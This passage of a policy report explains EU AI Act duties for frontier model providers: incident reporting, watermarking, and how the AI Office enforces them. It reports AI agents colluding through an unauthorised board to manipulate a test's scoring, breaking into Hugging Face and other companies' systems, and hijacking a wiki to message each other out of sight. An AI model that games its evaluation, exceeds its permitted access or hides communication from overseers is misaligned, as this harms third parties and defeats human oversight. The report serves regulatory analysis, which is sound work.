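- alerts, who reviewed them, and what that person decided

The company should store these records where the model cannot change them, and synchronise clocks across systems so that investigators can put events in order. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

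A two-day deadline also requires people who can act at night and on weekends. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, or five or six with holidays and illness. The person on duty must be able to stop a test or shut off a model without waiting for a manager.

The number of alerts can be a bigger problem. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would have to check 1,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, or a full day's work for about 31 people. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this is the main practical weakness of monitoring agents through their chain of thought. Investigators can find the suspicious passage in one record afterwards, but finding it among millions of records in time to act is much harder.

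### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The best independent account is by METR and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

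The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could manipulate it.

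Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5%.

Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. This is the kind of insider threat that the Code's security measures should prevent, even if the agents were not trying to steal weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other third parties' systems.

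| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on duty let the test continue |
| 7 to 13 July | Period that METR and Redwood investigated |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 31 July | Commission officials say that OpenAI has briefed them |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its power to enforce the model duties |
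| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted earlier to some of the signals. The 27 June alert shows why records need to cover decisions as well as events. The monitoring worked, but the people who saw the alert decided that they did not need to stop the test.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. The AI Office would need independent evidence on all three to judge whether OpenAI had fulfilled its duties.

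### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The attack easily fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. It may not meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The strongest argument that it qualifies is that the agents seriously harmed property by taking over servers and copying private code, but the Act does not define how much harm is serious.

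Küsters gives another reason why the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to models already on the market. The model that did most of the work was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing internally.

The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that argument. As the Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, Sol is a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI must report serious incidents that involve it. The Code sets no minimum for Sol's share of the activity. A reasonable suspicion that its involvement led to the breach "directly or indirectly" is enough. OpenAI might reply that the attack would have happened without Sol, but OpenAI would have needed more than five days to establish that.

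Recital 115 also refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude everything that happens inside a company. But a recital cannot override an article. Küsters' argument would be weaker still if the unreleased model came from the same large pre-training run as a product on the market, because the Commission treats such versions as one model.

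OpenAI has signed the Code, so the safest reading is that it should have reported the attack within five days of suspecting Sol's involvement. If the company had used only its unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, although the victims would have suffered the same harm. Küsters recommends that the Commission close this gap with guidance or a special reporting procedure. Aviation provides a precedent, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

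### What the Commission knew and when

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing frontier AI models gone rogue* reports that Anthropic found this when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's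 disclosure.

Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI could have briefed the Commission privately while Parliament and the public knew nothing until 21 July. But the officials did not say when OpenAI briefed them, and a briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report. If OpenAI had recognised Sol's involvement by 13 July, the first report would have been due by 18 July, three days before the public announcement. Without knowing when OpenAI recognised Sol's involvement and when it filed any formal report, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

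The officials also said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Anthropic's search shows why such monitoring matters for reporting. The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that does not check its records could put off reporting indefinitely. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and others to report them.

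### Incidents without obvious harm

In a second OpenAI case, the company's agents took over an unused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI then confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company has filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when OpenAI sent it.

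Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The episode may be closer to what the Code calls a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, and the company must include relevant near misses in its report on any later serious incident.

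The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June could also have counted as near misses. A short, confidential notice within a fixed time would have given the AI Office a chance to ask questions before the attack in July. The threshold for such notices is hard to set, because agents often break small rules and a large number of trivial notices would be of little use. A sensible minimum would be unauthorised access to a system outside the company, which would cover both the wiki and Hugging Face, whether or not the model was on the market.

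## Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it

Many model developers are also providers of AI systems, because they sell chatbots or image generators built on their own models. Article 50 of the Act sets transparency duties for AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 does not cover a company that supplies only a model, but the Commission encourages such a company to build in marking that its customers can use.

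Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Companies that use the systems have separate duties, including visibly labelling deepfakes. A developer that makes a deepfake advertisement with its own tool must meet both sets of duties.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

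This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to every system on the market, whatever its launch date. The provider must give the notice by the first interaction, in a form that suits children if they are likely to use the system. The provider can leave it out if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The duty covers only direct interaction, so it does not apply when a customer adviser properly reviews an AI-drafted reply before sending it.

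Disclosure is harder for agents because their provider often cannot foresee whom they will contact. For example, an agent that books a table may reach the restaurant's owner or its software. The European Commission therefore expects providers to design agents to identify themselves and the person they act for whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human.

### Which output needs a mark

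The marking duty also began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers do not have to mark output generated before 2 August.

Source code, very short text, messages between machines and a model's chain of thought are exempt from marking. Light editing is also exempt, which the Commission says includes spelling corrections and translations, but not summaries or substantial rewrites.

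The law requires providers to mark AI-generated content and to supply a way to detect the mark. Together, the marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) pointed out that these terms overlap. For example, "reliability" could mean either that attackers cannot remove a watermark or that it does not make the text worse. The Commission has since defined reliability as accuracy on unaltered content, and robustness as accuracy after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks.

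The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), called the transparency code below, sets out more specific measures. It is voluntary and separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories normally need to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

### Signed metadata

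Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. The most widely used standard for signing it is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. For an AI-generated image, it works roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes a statement that AI made the image.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
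4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and verify the signature with the matching public key.

If someone has changed the image or the statement, the check fails. False alarms should be rare, because they would require a stolen key, a wrongly issued certificate or a false statement by the signer. The weakness is missed detections. The check detects no screenshots, because they contain none of the original metadata. Converting or re-saving a file can also strip the metadata, as Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

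Some cameras and phones use C2PA for the opposite purpose, to show that a photograph is real. Leica's M11-P camera and Google's Pixel 10 phone sign pictures with a key kept in secure hardware, where it is harder to steal. The signature shows which device took the picture, but not what was in front of the lens, so someone could photograph an AI-generated image on a good screen and get a valid signature.

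### Invisible watermarks in images and sound

An invisible watermark is part of the image or sound itself, so a screenshot of the image still contains it. In a simple version, a secret key determines whether the generator makes each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker. The detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by +1 or −1 according to the same key, and adds up the results. In an unmarked image, the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out.

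Suppose an image has a million pixels (N) whose brightness has a standard deviation (σ) of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. The watermark changes each pixel by just one step (a). The detection score is:

**z = (N × a) / (σ × √N) = 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 20**

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the average for unmarked images. A score of 20 leaves practically no chance of an accidental match. If someone crops away three quarters of the image, the score is still 10, provided the detector can identify which part is left. But rotating the image by a few degrees moves the pixels out of line with the pattern, and the score falls to about zero even though the picture looks almost the same.

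Newer systems, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks trained to recognise the mark after common changes to the content. OpenAI puts SynthID watermarks in the images and audio it generates. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners.

The transparency code requires signatories to test their marks against compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and re-recording sound through a microphone. They must also consider deliberate attacks, including regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the image with new pixels, and copying, in which an attacker transfers a genuine watermark to a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. A detector that almost never wrongly flags ordinary photographs could still flag a real one that carries a copied watermark.

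### Statistical watermarks in text

Plain text has no pixels to adjust and cannot carry metadata. But a language model usually picks each token at random from several likely candidates, and a watermark can leave a pattern in those choices. The best-known method, token biasing, comes from researchers at the University of Maryland, who published it in 2023:

1. A secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
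2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, and the model picks one token.
3. The new token produces a new division for the next choice.
4. To check a text, a detector with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

The detection score is:

**z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)**

T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, about 100 of the 200 tokens in an unmarked text should be green by chance. In the table, the watermark raises the green share of an unedited text to 70%:

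| Text | Green tokens | Score | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 35 | 2.8 | About 0.3% |
| 200 tokens, every fourth one replaced | 120 | 2.8 | About 0.3% |

Replacing a quarter of the tokens weakens the evidence as much as deleting three quarters of the text, because each replacement also changes how the vocabulary is divided for the next token. If a university checked 10,000 short student-written answers with a threshold of 2.8, it would wrongly flag about 30. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer answers but miss more watermarked text. The real false-alarm rate can also be higher than the calculated rate, because the formula assumes that tokens are independent, while real texts repeat phrases.

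Token biasing sometimes makes the model choose a slightly worse word because it is green. Claude's watermark instead uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. The key supplies the random numbers used to choose each word, without changing the model's probabilities.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first method of this kind in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that word. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The formula gives 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the software picks "grey". Over many such choices, it would still pick "overcast"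 60% of the time. The detector looks for words with unusually high values of r. SynthID-Text replaces the formula with a knockout tournament between candidate words.

Critics complained in August that watermarking would make AI writing worse. Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind experiment on live Gemini traffic, which found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the transparency code, says quality suffers only in very short texts. The code therefore requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

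All these methods need a real choice between words, so they cannot mark text where only one continuation is right, as in a sum or a book title. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the text may contain too few of its own words for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It also warns that text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. A business could lose the watermark this way by accident, which would make it hard to call the watermark robust.

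Companies also differ in where they apply text watermarks. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit marking to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and leaves businesses that use its API to turn on watermarking themselves. Such a business may itself be the provider of an AI system, so it should check this setting before selling in the EU. China has its own labelling rules.

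### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also keep a record of what its system generated and check suspicious content against that record later. For text, it can log the output itself. For images and sound, it can store a fingerprint, a short description that stays similar when someone compresses or resizes the file. The record is on the provider's servers, so nobody can strip it from the content. Matching fails if the content has changed too much, if the provider has deleted the record, or if someone ran the model on their own computer.

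False matches become more likely as the record grows. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits, and the provider counts two as a match if they differ in at most 10. Two unrelated images with random fingerprints then have about a one in 100 million chance of matching. But if the provider compares one photograph with a billion stored fingerprints, it should expect about ten false matches. It could use longer fingerprints to make false matches rarer, or check the matches by other means.

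Logs of text raise privacy problems, since they can contain a user's private letters or a journalist's drafts. The transparency code makes logging and fingerprinting optional and does not accept them as the only technique. Signatories that use them may record only output, must let users control what is logged, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

### Why the code asks for several layers

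OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark in its images because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, while metadata can hold more information, such as which tool made the image and when. A signatory may use only one technique if it can prove that this works at least as well as the two combined. One technique is also enough for some closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product.

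Marking content with both metadata and a watermark works best against accidental loss of the marks, such as when someone shares a screenshot. It is less useful against a determined forger, who can remove the metadata with a screenshot and then try to remove the watermark by having another model redraw the image. The forger could also use a generator that adds no marks.

The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers on 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which has not signed the code for general-purpose AI models. Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, so each must show that its own methods are adequate.

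With so many providers, a reader who finds a suspicious text may not know whose detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. Metadata is easier to check because any software that supports C2PA can read it.

Detection must generally be free and open to anyone who may see the content, but signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts while those detectors remain less reliable. Anthropic has a free public checker for files, but only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can use its text detector. This restriction protects people from false accusations based on weak results, but it also defeats much of the purpose of marking text, because ordinary readers cannot currently find out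 whether an article carries Claude's watermark.

### No common standard for error rates

The transparency code requires "low error rates" but gives no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks with internal benchmarks and industry best practices. They may bring in independent experts but do not have to. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations of its marks includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

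*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) criticises Article 50 for requiring neither a shared test nor an independent audit, and warns that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual". The paper notes that researchers have already published suitable test methods and benchmarks, which the AI Office could use. The Office could set a false-alarm rate, say one in 100,000, and ask each provider what share of its marked content it detects at that rate. For text, providers would have to report results for several lengths, before and after paraphrasing, because a single average could hide the fact that a detector works on essays but fails on social media posts.

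The legal standard allows imperfect marks. *Watermarking* (2026) reads Article 50(2) as requiring a system that is technically adequate given the Act's conditions, including cost and the state of the art. A provider whose watermark does not survive a full paraphrase has therefore not necessarily broken the law, but its legal position is much weaker if it never tested for paraphrasing.

### What a provider of open weights can guarantee

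Article 50 has no exemption for open-source AI systems. A company that releases a free image generator as a finished application must mark its output. If the company releases only the model's weights, it has supplied a component, so the duty to mark output falls on whoever builds a system with them and places it on the market.

The company can make marking the default, publish a detector, and test both before release, but it cannot make users keep the mark. The Maryland and SynthID-Text methods work in the software that picks each token, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can replace that software. A developer can instead train the model so that its weights produce a watermark, but further training by a user may weaken or remove it.

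Signed metadata has a related problem when the software signs files on the user's computer. The private key must be there too, so the user may be able to extract it and sign anything with it. The transparency code makes an exception for this situation in its rules on protecting keys. Under the code, providers of open-source systems also need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata, while other signatories must prohibit removal in their terms or documentation.

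A provider of open weights can therefore promise that its own release adds marks, and can publish test results showing how well those marks survive, but it cannot promise that content from its model will carry a mark.

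## How the AI Office enforces the rules, and what compliance costs

The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, which gained formal powers on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent two rounds of formal questions and publicly warned developers that it could take their models off the market, but it had not announced any fines.

### How a case proceeds

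Most cases begin informally. The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may intensify them now that it has formal powers, according to WSGR, an American law firm. If talks do not settle a concern, stronger steps are available:

| Step | Article of the Act | What it means for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Must supply documents and answers by a deadline |
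| Evaluation | 92 | Must give the AI Office or its experts access to the model |
| Request for measures | 93 | Must correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Pays up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court review | 101 | Can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine |

The example model completed 12% of its intrusion tasks in testing. If security firms report after its release in July 2027 that it breaks into systems far more often than that, the AI Office could ask the developer for the test logs, the number of attempts at each task and the tools the testers gave the model.

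If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also start an evaluation after an alert from the scientific panel. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the AI Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An ordinary customer account would not be enough, because the model's refusals would hide some of what it can do. Article 92 does not mention model weights, so a provider might refuse to hand them over. Testing a version with few safeguards on the provider's servers would usually avoid that dispute.

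Suppose the experts measure a success rate of 45%. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer could offer to give only verified security firms access to the model's hacking abilities. The Commission can make such an offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

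If the offer is inadequate, the AI Office can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, this could mean switching off access for EU customers within hours. These measures would work much less well for open weights, because even if the developer removes the download, people keep the copies they already have. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises companies that build on a model to design their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting.

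Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider normally has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. That court's ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

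Enforcement can take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect in August 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the case began. At that pace, a case opened against a model provider in December 2026 would end in late 2028, several generations of models later. Binding commitments would often be more useful than a fine, since they can change a company's behaviour while the model is still in use.

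### Fines for companies with safe models

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous, and refusing an information request is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request before fining it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

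A wrong answer can be negligent even if it was an innocent mistake. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP but forgets the computation it used to generate synthetic data. If its own run logs show a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company should have noticed the error. WSGR recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for replies, when to involve senior staff, and who checks the answers for legal problems and accuracy. Recording which log or dataset each figure came from would also help.

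Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That limit is in Article 99, for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. Article 101 has a single maximum, which covers both poor cooperation and breaches of the model duties:

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million |
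| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The smallest developers face the highest maximum relative to their size. The Act has a rule that applies the lower of the two limits to small and medium-sized companies. The AI Omnibus extended it to slightly larger ones, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But that rule comes from Article 99 and does not appear to cover fines on model providers, so a small developer would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

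### The first requests and the September warning

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The requests covered two main subjects. The first was security and safety, which the Commission raised with some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In October she added that the questions included whether models run in environments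 they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The second was copyright, on which the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said that some providers received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. Talking informally with the Commission can therefore spare a company formal questions, at least for a time, but outsiders then have less evidence of what the AI Office has asked.

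The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September. OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had taken over the German-language wiki, and researchers had published evidence that its agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

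A week later, Google disclosed a similar case. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,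 2026).

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. Lawyers point to the Act's research exemption. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it also covers risks from developing a model. However, the Commission would have to explain why the exemption does not protect tests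 of an unreleased model.

Both companies could also object to a fine because their agents broke into outside systems before 2 August, when Article 101 began to apply and gave the Commission the power to fine them. Their duties had already applied for a year by then. It would be safer to base a fine on a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody corrected, or on a misleading answer to the October questions. A fine for a misleading answer would also avoid the dispute about research.

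### Complaints, whistleblowers and staff

The AI Office doesn't have to depend on what companies disclose. It has opened three channels for outside information, which Yicai describes:

- Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive supervision.
- Companies that build on a model can report that its provider has not met its duties, for instance on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.
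- People who work with AI providers can report possible breaches confidentially.

The second channel could help a firm that builds a recruitment tool but cannot get the information it needs from the model's developer. The third may be the most important for safety, because employees often know about a problem, such as an ignored alert during a test, long before customers do. A whistleblower can also tell the AI Office which log to request, which makes it harder for the developer to respond vaguely.

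The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). As a rough estimate, if the unit formed nine teams of four, and each team needed 20 working days to test one model for one risk, they could complete 99 tests in a year of 220 working days. That would cover the four mandatory risks for about 25 models, but Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The staff would also have no time left to read Model Reports or pursue a case.

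The AI Office can draw on experts from the scientific panel and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. But few people anywhere can evaluate the most advanced models. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030.

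Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations called for the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computation and test results. More staff would make verification easier, but testing a finished model does not reveal how much computation went into training it.

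### What signing the Code changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Signing gives a company a known set of measures to follow and earns it more trust from the AI Office, but it does not prevent an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, and they are the first companies known to face detailed questions about specific incidents. Signing can make some questions harder to answer, because the AI Office can compare a company's conduct with the framework the company submitted. For example, a signatory that promised to isolate its test environments cannot easily argue that isolation was unnecessary.

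Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The objection about scope has some basis. For example, the Code requires reports of some cybersecurity breaches that may not be serious incidents under the Act. The objection about legal uncertainty is less convincing, since a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what "adequate" protection or "undue delay" means, and learns whether it was right only when the AI Office reacts.

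Meta therefore has to show compliance in its own way. For incident reporting, it could show the AI Office its internal deadline, which staff can act at night, and how quickly it handled earlier cases. If its deadline for a cybersecurity breach were ten days instead of the Code's five, it would have to explain why the extra time does not increase the risk. It would need similar evidence for its evaluations, risk limits and security. Christoph argues that more companies will have a reason to sign the Code if the AI Office visibly asks more of non-signatories.

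### Wider powers over products built on a provider's own model

Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office exclusively supervises AI systems that providers build on their own models. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, it also exclusively supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The exceptions include systems that financial institutions use under their own sector's rules.

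New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems. It can request information, inspect a company's premises, make its commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments, which add up until the company complies. Companies get procedural rights, including access to the file.

These powers are broader than those for models in one respect, because they include inspections of premises, which Articles 91 to 93 do not mention. If a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office could visit the developer's offices to check how the chatbot marks its output. But the AI Office would have to rely on written requests and access to the model to investigate whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon. This difference matters most when investigators suspect that a company's written answers are incomplete.

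A single supervisor is simpler for such a developer than 27 national authorities. Yicai reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. But the change gives the AI Office more work without solving its staffing problem. The office may have to choose between thousands of complaints about everyday products and a few difficult cases about dangerous models.

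### What compliance costs

Few public estimates exist of what it costs to comply with the rules for general-purpose AI models. The best-known estimates date from 2021, before lawmakers added those rules, and cover high-risk AI systems.

In its impact assessment that year, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. For a company without a quality management system, the supporting study estimated that setting one up would cost another €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, then predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's study, objected that this prediction applied the additional cost for a company with no existing controls to companies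 that already had some. All of these figures are forecasts, not measurements of what companies later spent.

For a model provider, the result depends even more on what the company would do without the law. The following calculation uses the example model. Its inputs are assumptions, with each employee costing €200,000 a year, and a provider should replace them with its own:

| Work | Annual cost | Would a careful developer do it anyway? |
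|---|---|---|
| Documentation, training summary and copyright policy (1 person) | €0.2 million | Partly |
| Round-the-clock incident desk (6 people) | €1.2 million | Probably |
| Evaluations and Model Report (8 people) | €1.6 million | Mostly |
| Protection of the weights (10 people) | €2.0 million | Yes |
| Outside evaluators for four risks | €1.0 million | Not always |
| **Total** | **€6.0 million** | |

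The training run used 11.8 million chip-hours, which cost €29.5 million at €2.50 an hour. The full compliance bill is about 20% of that. If the developer would pay for the incident desk, the evaluations and the security anyway, compliance adds only €1.2 million, or about 4%. The share therefore depends on which costs count as compliance. It also depends on the size of the run. If a larger developer employed the same team for a run ten times as expensive, the full bill would be about 2% of the run's cost.

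Delaying the release may cost more than staff. The example developer spends May and June assessing the model before releasing it. If it would otherwise have tested for only one month and the model earns €10 million a month, the extra month costs more in lost sales than all the compliance work. A company can shorten this delay by running tests during training and booking outside evaluators early, but not if the tests reveal a problem it has to fix.

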